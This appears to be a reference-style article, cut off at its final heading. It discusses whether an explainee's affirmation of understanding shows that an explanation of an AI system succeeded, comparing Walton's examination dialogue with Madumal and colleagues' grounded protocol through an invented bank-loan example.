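# Whether an explainee's affirmation of understanding shows that an explanation of an AI system has succeeded

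## What explaining an AI system is meant to achieve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. The systems range from programs that rank job applicants to chatbots that give reasons for their own answers. Much of the work concerns how to produce explanations, and a smaller part concerns the person who receives one and says "I understand". On one view, those words show that the explanation has worked, while on another, people can say them sincerely and be wrong, so only a test can settle whether it has. The disagreement is most direct in work on explanation dialogues. The philosopher Douglas Walton wanted an examination to follow the explanation, whereas Madumal and colleagues, who studied real conversations, accepted the listener's own acknowledgement instead.

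Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from the social sciences and loosely described explainable AI as an agent revealing the causes behind its own or another agent's decision. The explainer gives the explanation, and the explainee is the person who receives it. Miller complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and he set out what is known about how people explain things to each other. They explain why one thing happened rather than another, select one or two causes from many, and fit what they say to what they believe the other person already knows.

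Later definitions also require an explanation to be accurate about the system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation as a bridge between a model and a human that must be both accurate and easy to understand. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) goes further and proposes that an explanation is provably correct information that measurably contributes to the understanding of a representative of a target group. The paper proposes this after comparing four earlier definitions, one of which requires that the information make any representative of the group understand, while another requires only that it contribute to understanding.

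On that definition, a text that helps nobody is not an explanation. It is simpler to call whatever the explainer offers an explanation and treat its success as a separate question. The proposal also does not specify what counts as measuring, and its "representative" is a typical member of a group, such as a bank's customers. A bank could test its wording on a hundred customers and still not know whether the customer now on the phone has understood it. An affirmation is a move in the dialogue by which the explainee acknowledges an explanation or says that she understands it. It is at least evidence about that particular explainee.

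### What explainees receive

Three kinds of explanation are common. Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, a score for how much it contributed to the output, and usually displays the scores as a heatmap. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different result. *See What I Mean?* (2025) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan because their income is $5,000 below the threshold and is told that an income of $50,000 would bring approval. Large language models have made a third kind common, written reasons, in which the model gives an answer and then a prose account of why it gave that answer.

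Any of these can misdescribe the system. Correctness, which many researchers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the system's output. The faithfulness of written reasons is in doubt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models may produce coherent but misleading rationales, and that the usual methods of checking faithfulness do not suit them, partly because the same model can give different outputs and different reasons for the same input. Counterfactuals are easier to check, since a researcher can feed the altered input back into the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) did this with models that explained their own predictions and found that the proposed change flipped the prediction 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. This is encouraging for large models, but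 it covers only counterfactual explanations.

An explanation can be correct and still fall short, as an invented case shows. A bank's credit model refuses applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their income, unless their account is more than five years old. It accepts everyone else. The model refuses an applicant who has monthly payments of 1,350 and a monthly income of 3,000. The bank's system gives the reason that her payments are 45% of her income, which is over the limit. She says "I see", without having been told about the exception for older accounts.

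Everything she heard is true. The model refuses a loan exactly when debt payments exceed 40% of income and the account is no more than five years old. Payments of 1,200 would have put her at 40%, and she would have got the loan. But the refusal also depended on the age of her account, which the explanation left out. With a six-year-old account, she would have got the loan even at 45%. Miller found this kind of selection in everyday explanation, and a human clerk might well have left out the same condition.

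### Four things success can mean

Whether the bank's explanation succeeded depends on what it was meant to achieve. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) distinguishes between the goodness of an explanation, which an assessor can judge without a user present, the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, and the performance of the human and the system together. For the applicant, it helps to distinguish four slightly different outcomes: being satisfied with the explanation, understanding the explanation, understanding the system, and being able to act on what she learned.

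Satisfaction is the easiest aim to ask about, but questionnaires do not always separate it from understanding. The Explanation Satisfaction scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) includes an item on which users rate whether they understand the explanation of how the tool works. A high score can therefore reflect contentment, a belief that one has understood, or both. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and performance on tests, and its participants reported satisfaction with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but add no information.

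Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) use "satisfy" in a more demanding sense. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, they write that a main aim of the field is to satisfy the interests, goals and needs of the people a system affects. The applicant may have an interest in knowing whether the bank treated her fairly, and a pleasant message can leave her content without satisfying that interest.

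To understand the explanation, the applicant has to grasp that 45% is her payments divided by her income, that the bank's limit is 40%, and that her percentage is over that limit. Someone who took the 45% for an interest rate would not have understood the explanation. *See What I Mean?* distinguishes understandability, which is an attribute of the explanation, from understanding, which happens in the person. Clear wording makes understanding more likely but does not guarantee it.

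How much a person needs to understand about an AI system depends on their role. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, use the example of a system that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant wants to know why the system produced one output. The hiring manager needs to know how it uses information about applicants in general, and a developer needs to know how the code does this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that understanding why a model made a single prediction and understanding the whole model may be different types of understanding, since they need not draw on the same abilities. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) likewise says that adequate understanding depends on who needs to understand, what they need to understand and for what purpose.

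The applicant does not fully understand even her own refusal, which the bank could argue is all she needed to understand. She was refused because her payments were high and her account was not old enough, and she does not know that the account's age played any part.

An explanation can also be meant to help people act. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by the expected improvement it makes possible in a specified decision. They distinguish the best performance any agent could reach with the explanation, the part of that potential value that people's existing decisions do not already capture, and the explanation's actual effect on human decision-makers. The bank's message does fairly well by this standard. The applicant can work out from it that cutting her payments by 150 a month would bring her down to the limit, as would an income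 of 3,375. But if she was about to pay off that debt anyway, the message improves nothing, even if she understood every word. And if her account will pass the five-year mark in two months, her cheapest option is to wait, which the message gives her no reason to consider.

### Knowing that and knowing how

These outcomes overlap because "understanding" covers both what a person knows and what she can do. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. People can usually put what they comprehend into words. Both kinds of understanding range from shallow to deep, and the point at which understanding counts as deep depends on the domain and on what the explainee is trying to do.

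Their main example is a short computer program that prints the song about ninety-nine bottles, using a loop that repeats as long as a counter stays above zero. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the indented lines repeat while the condition holds. Someone with deeper comprehension also understands how the loop changes the counter that the condition tests, and may notice that the program will print "1 bottles". In practice, someone with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, and someone with deep enabledness can rearrange the code to correct the grammar.

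The same division sorts out what the applicant might have gained.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | She knows that 45% is over a limit of 40%. | She knows that the limit has an exception, and that her refusal depended on both. |
| Enabledness | She can work out that paying 150 less a month would get her accepted. | She can compare paying down debt with waiting, and can tell another applicant what to expect. |

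If she takes in the bank's message, she falls in the left-hand column, which is enough for some purposes. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that a long explanation aimed at deep understanding can be unnecessary and even annoying, and that people often want only a single fact or action.

They also hold that comprehension and enabledness grow together, and that extreme combinations, such as great skill with almost no grasp of why it works, are rare. Native speakers who use a tense perfectly but cannot explain it come close to that extreme. Conversely, a student may know a good deal about learning strategies but fail to recognise a problem that calls for one. So knowing a rule does not prove that a person can use it.

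In the article's own loan scenario, the client can do much more than say "I see." She can ask contrastive questions about her income, the amount and the term, change her inputs, and see how the decision changes. She may discover that small changes to several inputs work better than one large change. However, the scenario assumes that she already knows how to read counterfactual explanations and use them to question the system. The applicant in the credit case receives only one sentence and has nothing to experiment with.

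### Thinking one understands, and showing it

Perceived understanding is how well a person thinks she understands, and demonstrated understanding is what she shows by answering, predicting or acting. Buschmeier and colleagues expect the two to diverge, and they suspect that comprehension is more prone to this than enabledness. They offer no measurements, but the suspicion is plausible, because a person who tries to do something and fails usually finds out, whereas she can be wrong about how a system works for years without noticing. Buschmeier and colleagues sort the evidence an explainee gives in the same way. Saying "yes" or ticking a box for satisfaction counts as a claim to understand, while carrying out the right action, or asking a follow-up question that only someone who had understood would ask, counts as a demonstration.

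An explainee can claim to understand in two ways, and findings about one do not automatically apply to the other. An affirmation such as "I see" comes during the conversation and also signals that the explainer may go on. A self-report rating is a score that the explainee gives her own understanding on a questionnaire, usually after the explanation has ended. Much of the evidence in explainable AI consists of ratings. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people visual explanations from seven decision scenarios, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least previous exposure to such explanations gained most. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design did not allow them to measure mental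 models objectively, so the participants may have understood more or only felt that they did.

Researchers usually measure demonstrated understanding with forward simulation, a test in which the person predicts what the AI system will output for a given input. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists it as a measure of objective understanding and puts questionnaires and ratings under subjective understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues had participants practise on 20 cases, with feedback on what a simulated AI had decided, and then predict its decisions in 20 more without feedback. One could similarly ask the applicant whether the model will accept her brother, who has the same income and debts as she does and opened his account eight years ago. Going by what she heard, she should say no, but the model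 would accept him. Forward simulation also has limits, and Baer and colleagues call their participants' accuracy a proxy for understanding.

Choosing between a claim and a test requires knowing what would make either a good measure. Psychologists call the attribute that a measure is supposed to capture a "construct", and here the construct is some form of understanding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of scores, so it is not a property of the test itself. "I see" is therefore neither valid nor invalid in itself. It may be excellent evidence that the applicant is ready for the conversation to move on, but poor evidence that she could predict her brother's result.

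Such a reading may be wrong mainly because the measure leaves out part of the construct or because its scores depend on something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of the second problem from AI trials, in which superficial fluency or length alone raises scores. Affirmations can have both problems. A single "I see" does not show whether the explainee has understood the limit, the exception, or both, and people may say it out of politeness as easily as from understanding. Tests can have both problems too. Questions only about debt ratios would leave out the exception, and a question in banking jargon would partly measure vocabulary.

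### The argument for taking her word

The case for trusting the applicant's "I see" is seldom set out in full. It needs three premises.

- (A) She affirms only if it seems to her that she understands.
- (B) If it seems to her that she understands, she does understand the explanation.
- (C) Whoever understands the explanation understands the system's behaviour.

If all three premises are true, her affirmation shows that she understands how the model behaves. Premise A is about what people do in conversation, B is about how well they can judge their own minds, and C is about how well an explanation fits a system, which does not depend on the explainee.

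Hardly anyone would claim that these premises hold without exception, and the argument only needs them to hold usually. But the risk of error grows with each premise. Suppose that nine in ten people who affirm understanding do feel that they understand, that nine in ten of those understand the explanation, and that nine in ten of those understand the system. The argument then guarantees understanding of the system in only about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are invented, but they show how premises that each look safe can together carry a good deal of risk.

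How much of the argument a bank needs depends on what it wants the explanation to achieve. If it wants only satisfied customers, it needs almost none of the argument, because an applicant who says "I see" and hangs up without complaint is probably satisfied, though she may just be being polite. If the bank wants her to understand the message, it needs A and B. If it wants her to understand the model, C must hold as well. If it wants her to act on what she learned, even C is not enough, because people can understand something without being able to act on it.

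In the credit case, we can accept both A and B, since the applicant meant what she said and understood the message perfectly. The argument fails at C, because the message left out the exception. The bank could fix that by adding one sentence, without asking her anything. But no improvement in the wording would guarantee that a customer who says "I see" is sincere, or right about what she has understood. The applicant can't report the omission, because nothing she was told hints that the rule has an exception, so the explanation looks complete to her.

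## Walton's examination dialogue

An explainer who hears "I see" can accept it or ask a question to check. Walton's case for checking starts from his view, in *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (2004), that an explanation succeeds when understanding passes from the explainer to the explainee. This also distinguishes an explanation, which helps someone understand something she already accepts, from an argument, which gives her reasons to accept a statement she doubts. The applicant in the credit case already accepts that the bank refused her and wants to know why.

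Walton's example is an office photocopier. Bob knows roughly how photocopiers work, but not how to make this one copy on both sides of the page. Arlene has used it many times, and she can guess where Bob will get stuck because she knows which of its features are unusual. Walton generalises this into a list of conditions. The explainer must know something the explainee doesn't, and must have a fair idea of what the explainee takes for granted. The explainer then supplies a chain of reasoning that ends in the thing to be explained. The explainee must understand every premise and step, and so come to understand what they asked about. If only some of these conditions hold, the explainer has attempted an explanation but not succeeded.

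None of the success conditions requires the premises to be true or complete, so the bank's message could meet every condition even though it left out the exception for older accounts. The applicant has not failed to understand the exception, because the bank never included it as a premise.

Walton used "understanding" in a normative sense, which concerns how two people who reason together can fill gaps in each other's reasoning. He distinguished this from the feeling of having understood, which he warned is often misleading, citing the philosopher J. D. Trout on explanations that merely feel right. He modeled understanding using commitments, the statements that a person has gone on record as accepting during the dialogue. Both parties can see a commitment, whereas beliefs are often private, and people can be unsure even of their own. Commitments also have consequences. For example, a man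 who orders a hamburger in a diner commits himself to paying for it, even if he never says so.

"I understand" is a public statement too. If a public statement were enough to show understanding, the applicant's "I see" would settle the matter, even though Walton distrusted the feeling behind it. His account works better if her words also commit her to what follows from them. If she accepts the limit as the bank described it, she should also accept that payments of 50% are over it, and an explainer can ask her whether she does. But in his 2004 article, Walton did not try to say how to judge how well a particular explanation had succeeded.

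### The rules of CE

Walton turned the theory into a dialogue protocol, a set of rules for which moves each party may make, in what order, and when the dialogue ends. He called it CE, published it in 2007 and returned to it in 2011. It has an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage, and each party makes one move per turn. Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, describe how it runs. The explainer states something that both parties accept as true, and the explainee asks for an explanation of it. The explainer either offers one or admits to having none. After an explanation, the explainee can ask for a further one or acknowledge that she understands.

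Only the last of these moves concerns whether the explainee has understood. The first version of CE had no separate record of what she understood, so success depended on her own report. Her reply also determined whether the dialogue ended. In Arioua and Croitoru's formal version, the dialogue ends when she says that she understands the explanation of the main topic, or when the explainer has no explanation of it to give.

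Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, still defined success as a transfer of understanding, but added a way to check whether it had happened. The parties shift to an examination dialogue, which uses questions and answers to test what someone has said or understood. The explainee can still say "I understand", but the examination can show that she was wrong.

How much this adds depends on the questions. In his review of the social sciences, Miller reports the philosopher Michael Scriven's argument that a test of understanding has to ask for something the explainer has not already presented, because the explainee can recall what she was told without understanding it. The applicant could repeat "40%" without knowing what it was a percentage of, but she would have to apply the figure to say what would happen to a customer nobody has mentioned.

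Scriven's requirement also gives some practical content to the normative sense of understanding. An explainee who can answer new questions can work out what follows from the explanation as well as repeat it. The requirement makes the examination harder to write, because the examiner must know exactly what the explainer has already said. A question that is new to one customer may only test recall in another who received a longer message.

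### Who examines whom

Writers on explanation use "examination" for two different exchanges. In one, the explainee answers questions that test whether she has understood, as when a teacher sets a quiz. In the other, the explainer answers questions that test whether the explanation is sound, as when a barrister cross-examines an expert witness. A bad answer counts against the explainee's understanding in the first case and against the explanation in the second.

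Walton's papers use examination dialogue to question both experts and explainees. Walton (2006), in *Examination dialogue*, developed the idea as a way of critically questioning an expert's opinion, especially in law. In 2011, he used an examination to find out whether understanding had been transferred, which means questioning the person who lacked it. Arioua and Croitoru also read the 2011 version as a test of the explainee.

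*Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) describes a model closer to cross-examination. The explainee asks why something happened, and the explainer tells a story that accounts for it. If she finds an anomaly, a part of the story that doesn't make sense to her, the explainer tries to explain that too. She can then accept the result or, if she is still not satisfied, probe deeper, with both parties making examination moves until the story holds up or collapses. Bex and Walton call examination dialogue more adversarial than explanation, and they compare the person answering to a witness whose inconsistencies the other side can attack. They also suggest examining the questioner, but only to find out whether her "why?" was a request for an argument or for an explanation.

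An examination of this kind is little use for checking an affirmation, because an explainee who thinks she understands has no reason to start one. The protocol doesn't help either. It requires the explainee to respond to every explanation by saying whether she understands, but players are committed only to the claims, arguments and explanations they put forward and to the claims they concede. If the applicant said "I see", she would not be making a commitment that the bank could hold her to.

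Probing an explanation is clearly useful when the explainer is an AI system that may be wrong about itself. McBurney and Parsons, in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, an article in Walton's memory, propose a dialogue in which a person or a machine questions an explanation of an automated decision. The questions might ask for clarification, draw out hidden assumptions or consequences, or expose inconsistencies between replies. For claims that rest on expertise, they borrow Walton's critical questions about expert opinion, such as whether the expert is reliable and whether the opinion is based on evidence. They add a question about whether the expert stands to gain if others believe the opinion, as a bank could.

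An applicant who asked whether the model refuses everyone above 40% might well learn about the exception for older accounts, but she would have to think of asking. Testing the explainee can catch a customer who says "I see" without having understood, even if she is sincere, but it will catch a defect in the explanation only if the examiner looks for one. In the argument for trusting an affirmation, testing the explainee bears mainly on premises A and B, about her sincerity and her judgement of her own mind, while probing the explanation bears on C, about whether the explanation fits the system.

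### A record of what is not yet understood

Arioua and Croitoru added two records to CE to make it a formal system for judging whether an explanation had succeeded. One lists the statements the explainer is committed to, which helps to catch an explainer who contradicts an earlier one. The other, which they call the understanding store, lists what the explainee does *not* yet understand. Something goes on the list when she asks for an explanation of it and comes off when she says she understands that explanation. The dialogue has succeeded if the list is empty at the end.

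Suppose the applicant is a little more inquisitive than before and asks what the 45% means.

| Move | On the list afterwards |
|---|---|
| The bank states that it has refused the loan | Nothing |
| She asks why | The refusal |
| The bank says that 45% is over its limit of 40% | The refusal |
| She asks about the 45% | The refusal, the 45% |
| The bank says that it is her monthly payments divided by her monthly income | The refusal, the 45% |
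| She says that she understands the 45% | The refusal |
| She says that she understands the refusal | Nothing |

This is more informative than a single "I see" at the end, because it shows which part of the message gave her trouble and lets either party go back to an earlier point. The system also forbids circular explanations, so the bank could not explain the refusal by the 45% and then explain the 45% by the refusal. But each item is removed from the list in the table only because she says she understands it. The exception for older accounts is never added to the list, because she never asks about it. The list is empty at the end, and the explanation counts as a success.

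Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that an empty list can't guarantee understanding, and they mention Walton's examination as an alternative. Their protocol does not let the explainee withdraw a declaration that she has understood. They justify this by assuming that she is prudent and declares understanding only when she is sure, though they acknowledge that people can have an illusion of understanding and might deserve a second chance. The assumption leaves out the hardest case, because a person under such an illusion is sure. An applicant who said "I see" and a minute later remembered a colleague who got a loan at 45% could not then say that the explanation no longer made sense to her.

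The only other way an item can leave the list is through argument. If the explainee doubts a statement in the explanation, the parties can shift to arguing about it, and if the explainer wins, the statement comes off her list. But by Walton's own distinction, winning an argument shows that a statement deserves acceptance, not that anyone understands it. A bank could prove to a customer that its limit is 40% even if the customer had no idea what the limit applied to.

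The explainee is probably more reliable when she says she doesn't understand than when she says she does. Walton's 2004 article describes EDGE, a program by the computer scientist Alison Cawsey, which had a "what?" button for users who were lost but could not say why. A user who presses it may not know what she has missed, but she is probably right that she is lost. A user who has misunderstood without noticing has no reason to press it and may say she understands.

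### Examining the applicant

Suppose the bank's system tests the applicant after she says "I see". By Scriven's standard, asking her what the limit is would only test her memory. A better question is whether the model would have accepted her with monthly payments of 1,150. She has to divide 1,150 by her income of 3,000, which gives 38.3%, and see that this is below the 40% limit, so the model would have accepted her.

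If she says no, she may have taken the 45% for an interest rate, thought the bank's refusal was final, or made a mistake in the division. The examiner would have to ask how she reached her answer. If she says yes, she has probably applied the limit correctly, but she might only have the general idea that less debt is better. A further question about payments of 1,250 would help distinguish these possibilities. Those payments are 41.7% of her income, so the model would still reject her application, whereas someone who knew only that less debt is better might expect approval.

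The examiner then asks about a customer with her income and her original payments of 1,350, but a six-year-old account. As with her brother, anyone who reasons correctly from the message will say no, but the model would accept this customer.

| Question | Answer that follows from the message | What the model does | If she says yes | If she says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments of 1,150, same account | Yes | Accepts | She can probably apply the limit | She has misread the message or made a slip |
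| Payments of 1,350, six-year-old account | No | Accepts | She has guessed, or has heard about the exception elsewhere | She has probably understood the message, which is incomplete |

The examiner therefore needs two sets of answers, one worked out from the explanation and one taken from the model. If the applicant gives a wrong answer where the two sets agree, the examiner has reason to check what she understood. If her answer matches the explanation but not the model, the examiner has reason to check what the bank told her. An examiner who marked only by the model's behaviour would fail her on the second question because she had understood the bank's message. Marking only by the message would pass her, but the examiner wouldn't notice that the message was incomplete.

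Her correct answers should be interpreted with the same care. If she says yes to the question about the older account, her answer matches the model, but it shouldn't count as a success for the explanation, because the bank's message didn't include that information.

The bank's purpose determines whether the examination should include the question about the older account. Walton held that standards of success vary with the kind of dialogue, so an explanation can be good enough for ordinary conversation and still fail as a scientific one. If the bank meant only to tell the applicant how a lower debt would change her result, the first question is a fair test and the second is too demanding. If the bank meant her to understand the model's rule, the examination needs both questions.

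### Marking the answers

One objection is that an examination needs an examiner who knows the right answers. Walton could largely assume this, because he required the explainer to have some knowledge the explainee lacks. Arlene, for example, can see whether Bob has got his two-sided copies. An AI system that gives written reasons for its output may not meet this condition, since those reasons can misdescribe what drove the output. If the bank's system relied on its own message, it would wrongly tell the applicant that a six-year-old account made no difference, and she would agree.

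The bank doesn't need an expert who understands the model to check answers about what the model would do, because it can enter payments of 1,350 and a six-year-old account and see what comes out. The examiner can mark the applicant's prediction against that output, regardless of the written reasons. This works less well for questions about *why* the model did something, because the output alone doesn't answer them. Someone also has to think of changing the age of the account. With three inputs, an examiner can try them all in a few minutes, but with three hundred, and exceptions that depend on several at once, an omission could go unnoticed even after a great many questions.

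A right answer is also only evidence of understanding, because the applicant could guess, and on a yes-or-no question she has an even chance of guessing correctly. But it can still be stronger evidence than "I see". Suppose that half of a bank's customers understand its limit, and that 95% of those who understand it get the question about 1,150 right, as do half of the others. A right answer then raises the probability that a customer understands from 50% to about 66%. If 95% of those who understand say "I see", and 80% of the others do too, hearing it raises the probability only to about 54%. These figures are invented, and a bank whose confused customers rarely said "I see" would get different ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people give a reply when they understand than when they don't, and Scriven's new questions are a way to widen that difference.

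Walton would do better to defend his examination as stronger evidence of understanding than an explainee's affirmation. His theory might seem to make the examination more than evidence, because if understanding consists in the position a person has taken in a dialogue, then perhaps giving the right answers is understanding. But a person also takes a position when she makes a lucky guess or says "I understand". To distinguish those words from a good answer, Walton has to allow that a person can take the right position without having understood.

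## A protocol in which the explainee's affirmation replaces the test

Walton arrived at his examination by reasoning about what an explanation is for. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) objected that his models were idealised and not based on data. They collected 398 explanation dialogues, labelled the moves people made in them, and used the results to build a protocol for AI systems. In this protocol, either the explainee acknowledges the explanation or the conversation moves on, and there is no examination.

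### Where the dialogues came from

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) describe the six sources in an earlier version of the work, *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

| Source | Explainee | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews by journalists with various people | The journalist | 88 |
| Interviews with the Australian politician Malcolm Turnbull | Various journalists | 30 |
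| Chatbot logs from the 2016 Loebner Prize | The human judges | 68 |
| Logs of the chatbot Eliza | The chatbot | 17 |
| "Ask me anything" sessions on Reddit | Many users | 50 |
| Transcripts of US Supreme Court cases | Several people questioning one speaker | 145 |

They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build a theory from their material instead of testing an existing one. They first labelled short stretches of transcript by hand, for example as a "why" question or an explanation. Then they grouped the labels and used their order to work out how an explanation dialogue runs.

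The 2019 version has 17 labels, including two for acknowledgement. "Explainee affirmation" marks where the explainee acknowledges an explanation, and "explainer affirmation" marks where the explainer acknowledges that acknowledgement. If the applicant in the credit case said "I see" and a clerk answered "Good", the transcript would contain one of each. Any acknowledgement of an explanation counts as explainee affirmation, so "right" and "thanks" presumably qualify as well as "I understand".

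A typical dialogue of each of the six types contained several explanations and several affirmations. The spoken dialogues probably had more affirmations than were counted, because the transcripts left out nods. Arguments were common when people talked to people, except on Reddit, and rare when they talked to chatbots.

### How the protocol runs

The protocol treats an explanation as a game between an explainer and an explainee. The game can open with a question, an explanation or an argument. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks what the explainee meant. After an explanation, the explainee can affirm it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A follow-up question leads to further explanation, and the players can repeat this as often as they like while they stay on the same topic. A dispute opens an argument dialogue inside the explanation, where the players can counter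 an argument, accept it or explain further. A question about a new topic starts a new dialogue.

The 2019 paper compares its protocol with Bex and Walton's model, in which the explainee can probe an explanation until it holds up or fails. The new protocol keeps the probing, as argument, but removes any step that decides whether the explanation succeeded. Madumal and colleagues write that the "examination" in their protocol is "simply the explainee affirming that they have understood the explanation", and that the model proceeds "without an explicit form of explanation evaluation". The coders had recorded only that someone acknowledged an explanation, but Madumal and colleagues here treat that acknowledgement as a statement that the person understood it.

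The protocol also allows an explanation dialogue to end on either an affirmation or an explanation, so an affirmation is not required. This follows the data, in which the most likely last move was an explanation, followed by an affirmation by the *explainer*, in every type of dialogue except the Reddit sessions.

A dialogue that ended on an explanation could still have contained earlier affirmations. The coders also treated a dialogue as over when someone asked about a new topic, so if a journalist listened to an answer and then changed the subject, they counted the dialogue as ending on an explanation. She may have moved on because she was satisfied with the answer, had given up on it, or was short of time.

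In one version of the credit case, the applicant asks why the bank refused her, hears that 45% is over its limit of 40%, and says "I see". In another, she hears the same sentence and hangs up. Both are complete dialogues under the protocol. Arioua and Croitoru's system would distinguish them, because in the second the refusal would still be on the list of things she does not understand. Madumal and colleagues keep no such list. They also leave commitments undefined, because they could not observe any in their transcripts, so an applicant who says "I see" has not committed herself to anything she could be held to when questioned later.

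### What the validation tested

The team then tried the protocol on people talking to an artificial agent while playing *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game in which two players compete to build train routes between cities. One player had the help of a software agent that predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and eye-tracking data. Each of the agent's messages gave a prediction and a reason for it, such as that the opponent kept looking at a certain path. A hidden experimenter put these messages into words without the players' knowledge. This setup, called a Wizard of Oz study, let the team collect natural replies without first building a program that could hold a conversation.

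Fourteen people from one university, aged 23 to 31, played games of up to half an hour. They produced 101 explanation dialogues, about seven each, and 96 of these fitted the protocol.

The paper's worked example shows how little the protocol requires of the explainee. The agent reported that the opponent was looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and would try to extend it to Kansas City. The player asked whether the opponent was going to Pittsburgh, and the agent described a path from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player disagreed and said that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The agent accepted this because the opponent was now looking at El Paso, and the dialogue ended without the player ever having affirmed an explanation. The player may have understood exactly how the agent used the opponent's gaze, or may have been watching the board and ignoring the agent's reasons.

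The figure of 96 out of 101 measures whether the moves in each chat came in an order that the protocol permits. It slightly overstates even that, because the hidden experimenter was following the protocol, so one side of every conversation conformed by design. It does not measure understanding, because a player who misread every prediction and typed "ok" would have counted in the model's favour just like a player who read them all correctly. The experimenters could have told these players apart with a small forward simulation, by showing them an opponent who kept looking at a particular route and asking what the agent would predict.

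Madumal and colleagues attribute the five failures to parallel moves, which the protocol does not allow for. One sequence went from an explanation to an affirmation, then to a follow-up question, and then to an argument. If the affirmation came from the player, as seems likely, the player acknowledged an explanation and almost at once began to dispute the matter. Anyone who had treated the affirmation as a test result would have declared the explanation a success too early.

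### From how explanations end to whether they work

There is a good case for modelling AI explanations on human ones. People tend to attribute beliefs and intentions to intelligent systems, so they will probably expect these systems to explain things as people do. It should also be easier for a system to adapt to that expectation than for everyone to learn an unfamiliar way of talking. Madumal and colleagues hypothesise that people will understand and accept such explanations more readily.

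The fact that people explain things to each other without setting tests does not justify letting an AI system take the explainee's word for it, even if AI systems should explain things as people do. That fact only describes how explanations end, and an explanation can end without having worked.

A defender could reply that people's habit of accepting an affirmation without checking it is still some evidence that affirmations are reliable. Customers would count their change if shops often got it wrong, and people would have learned to check for misunderstandings if these were common and serious. This argument is fairly persuasive for colleagues who will talk again tomorrow, when a misunderstanding is likely to be noticed, but much less so for an applicant who talks to the bank's system once. The transcripts don't show how often the habit leaves a misunderstanding unnoticed, because they don't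 record what any explainee could say or do afterwards.

The 2018 version calls the model's inability to evaluate an explanation a key limitation. It reports that no such evaluation occurred in the dialogues, but that teaching sessions or verbal examinations would probably have given a different result. It also suggests that an affirmation might need "further processing" to serve as an evaluation, but doesn't say what that would involve.

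In most of the six sources, it would have been odd for the explainer to test the explainee. A politician does not quiz his interviewer, and a lawyer before the Supreme Court does not ask a justice to repeat the argument back. Judges in the Loebner Prize, a contest to tell chatbots from people, were assessing the explainer and had little interest in learning from it. Eliza, a program from the 1960s, produced its replies by matching patterns in the user's text, so an acknowledgement from it is not evidence that it understood. People do test each other when they are responsible for what the other person does next, as driving instructors routinely do. A bank that wants its customers to be able to act on a refusal is in some ways more like the instructor than the politician.

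*Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026) examines human conversations in which nobody checked whether the explainee understood. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg had people rate ten pieces of music, and a statistical model estimated their personality traits from the ratings. Each person then chatted with another participant, the operator, who could see the estimates and charts of what had produced them. Of the 35 dialogues, 13 dealt with the reasons for a prediction.

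One person asked why the model had scored them so low on openness. The operator answered that the person did not prefer high-energy, loud music. The person replied that none of the pieces had seemed high-energy or loud, "but ok, I see". The model had actually predicted that the person did prefer such music, and the operator had presumably misread a chart. Later in the chat the person admitted struggling to understand the openness rating, and soon afterwards wrote "i see now", although the operator had said nothing more about it. The operator then moved on to another trait.

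This single case doesn't show how often such things happen. But in a natural conversation, the explainee affirmed understanding at the point where people normally would, although the explanation was the reverse of the truth. Under the 2019 protocol, the exchange about openness could have ended at "ok, I see".

The Gothenburg researchers also wanted to learn from human conversation, and they rewrote the chats as exchanges between a user and a dialogue system. But they corrected explanations in which an operator had contradicted the model. They also proposed that a system should treat a sign of confusion as a request for an explanation, even where the operator had not responded to it. A dialogue can therefore take its form from what people do while its content is held to a different standard.

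Madumal and colleagues set out to design a protocol for holding a conversation, and none of this counts against it for that purpose. It lets an explainee ask questions and raise objections, which usually show more about what she has understood than "I see" does. A quiz after every message would have been intolerable in a twenty-minute game. A designer could still add a test for the cases that deserve one, because the protocol's formal framework lets one kind of dialogue open inside another, as it already does for arguments. Madumal and colleagues left tests out because their transcripts contained none.

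### How later protocols close

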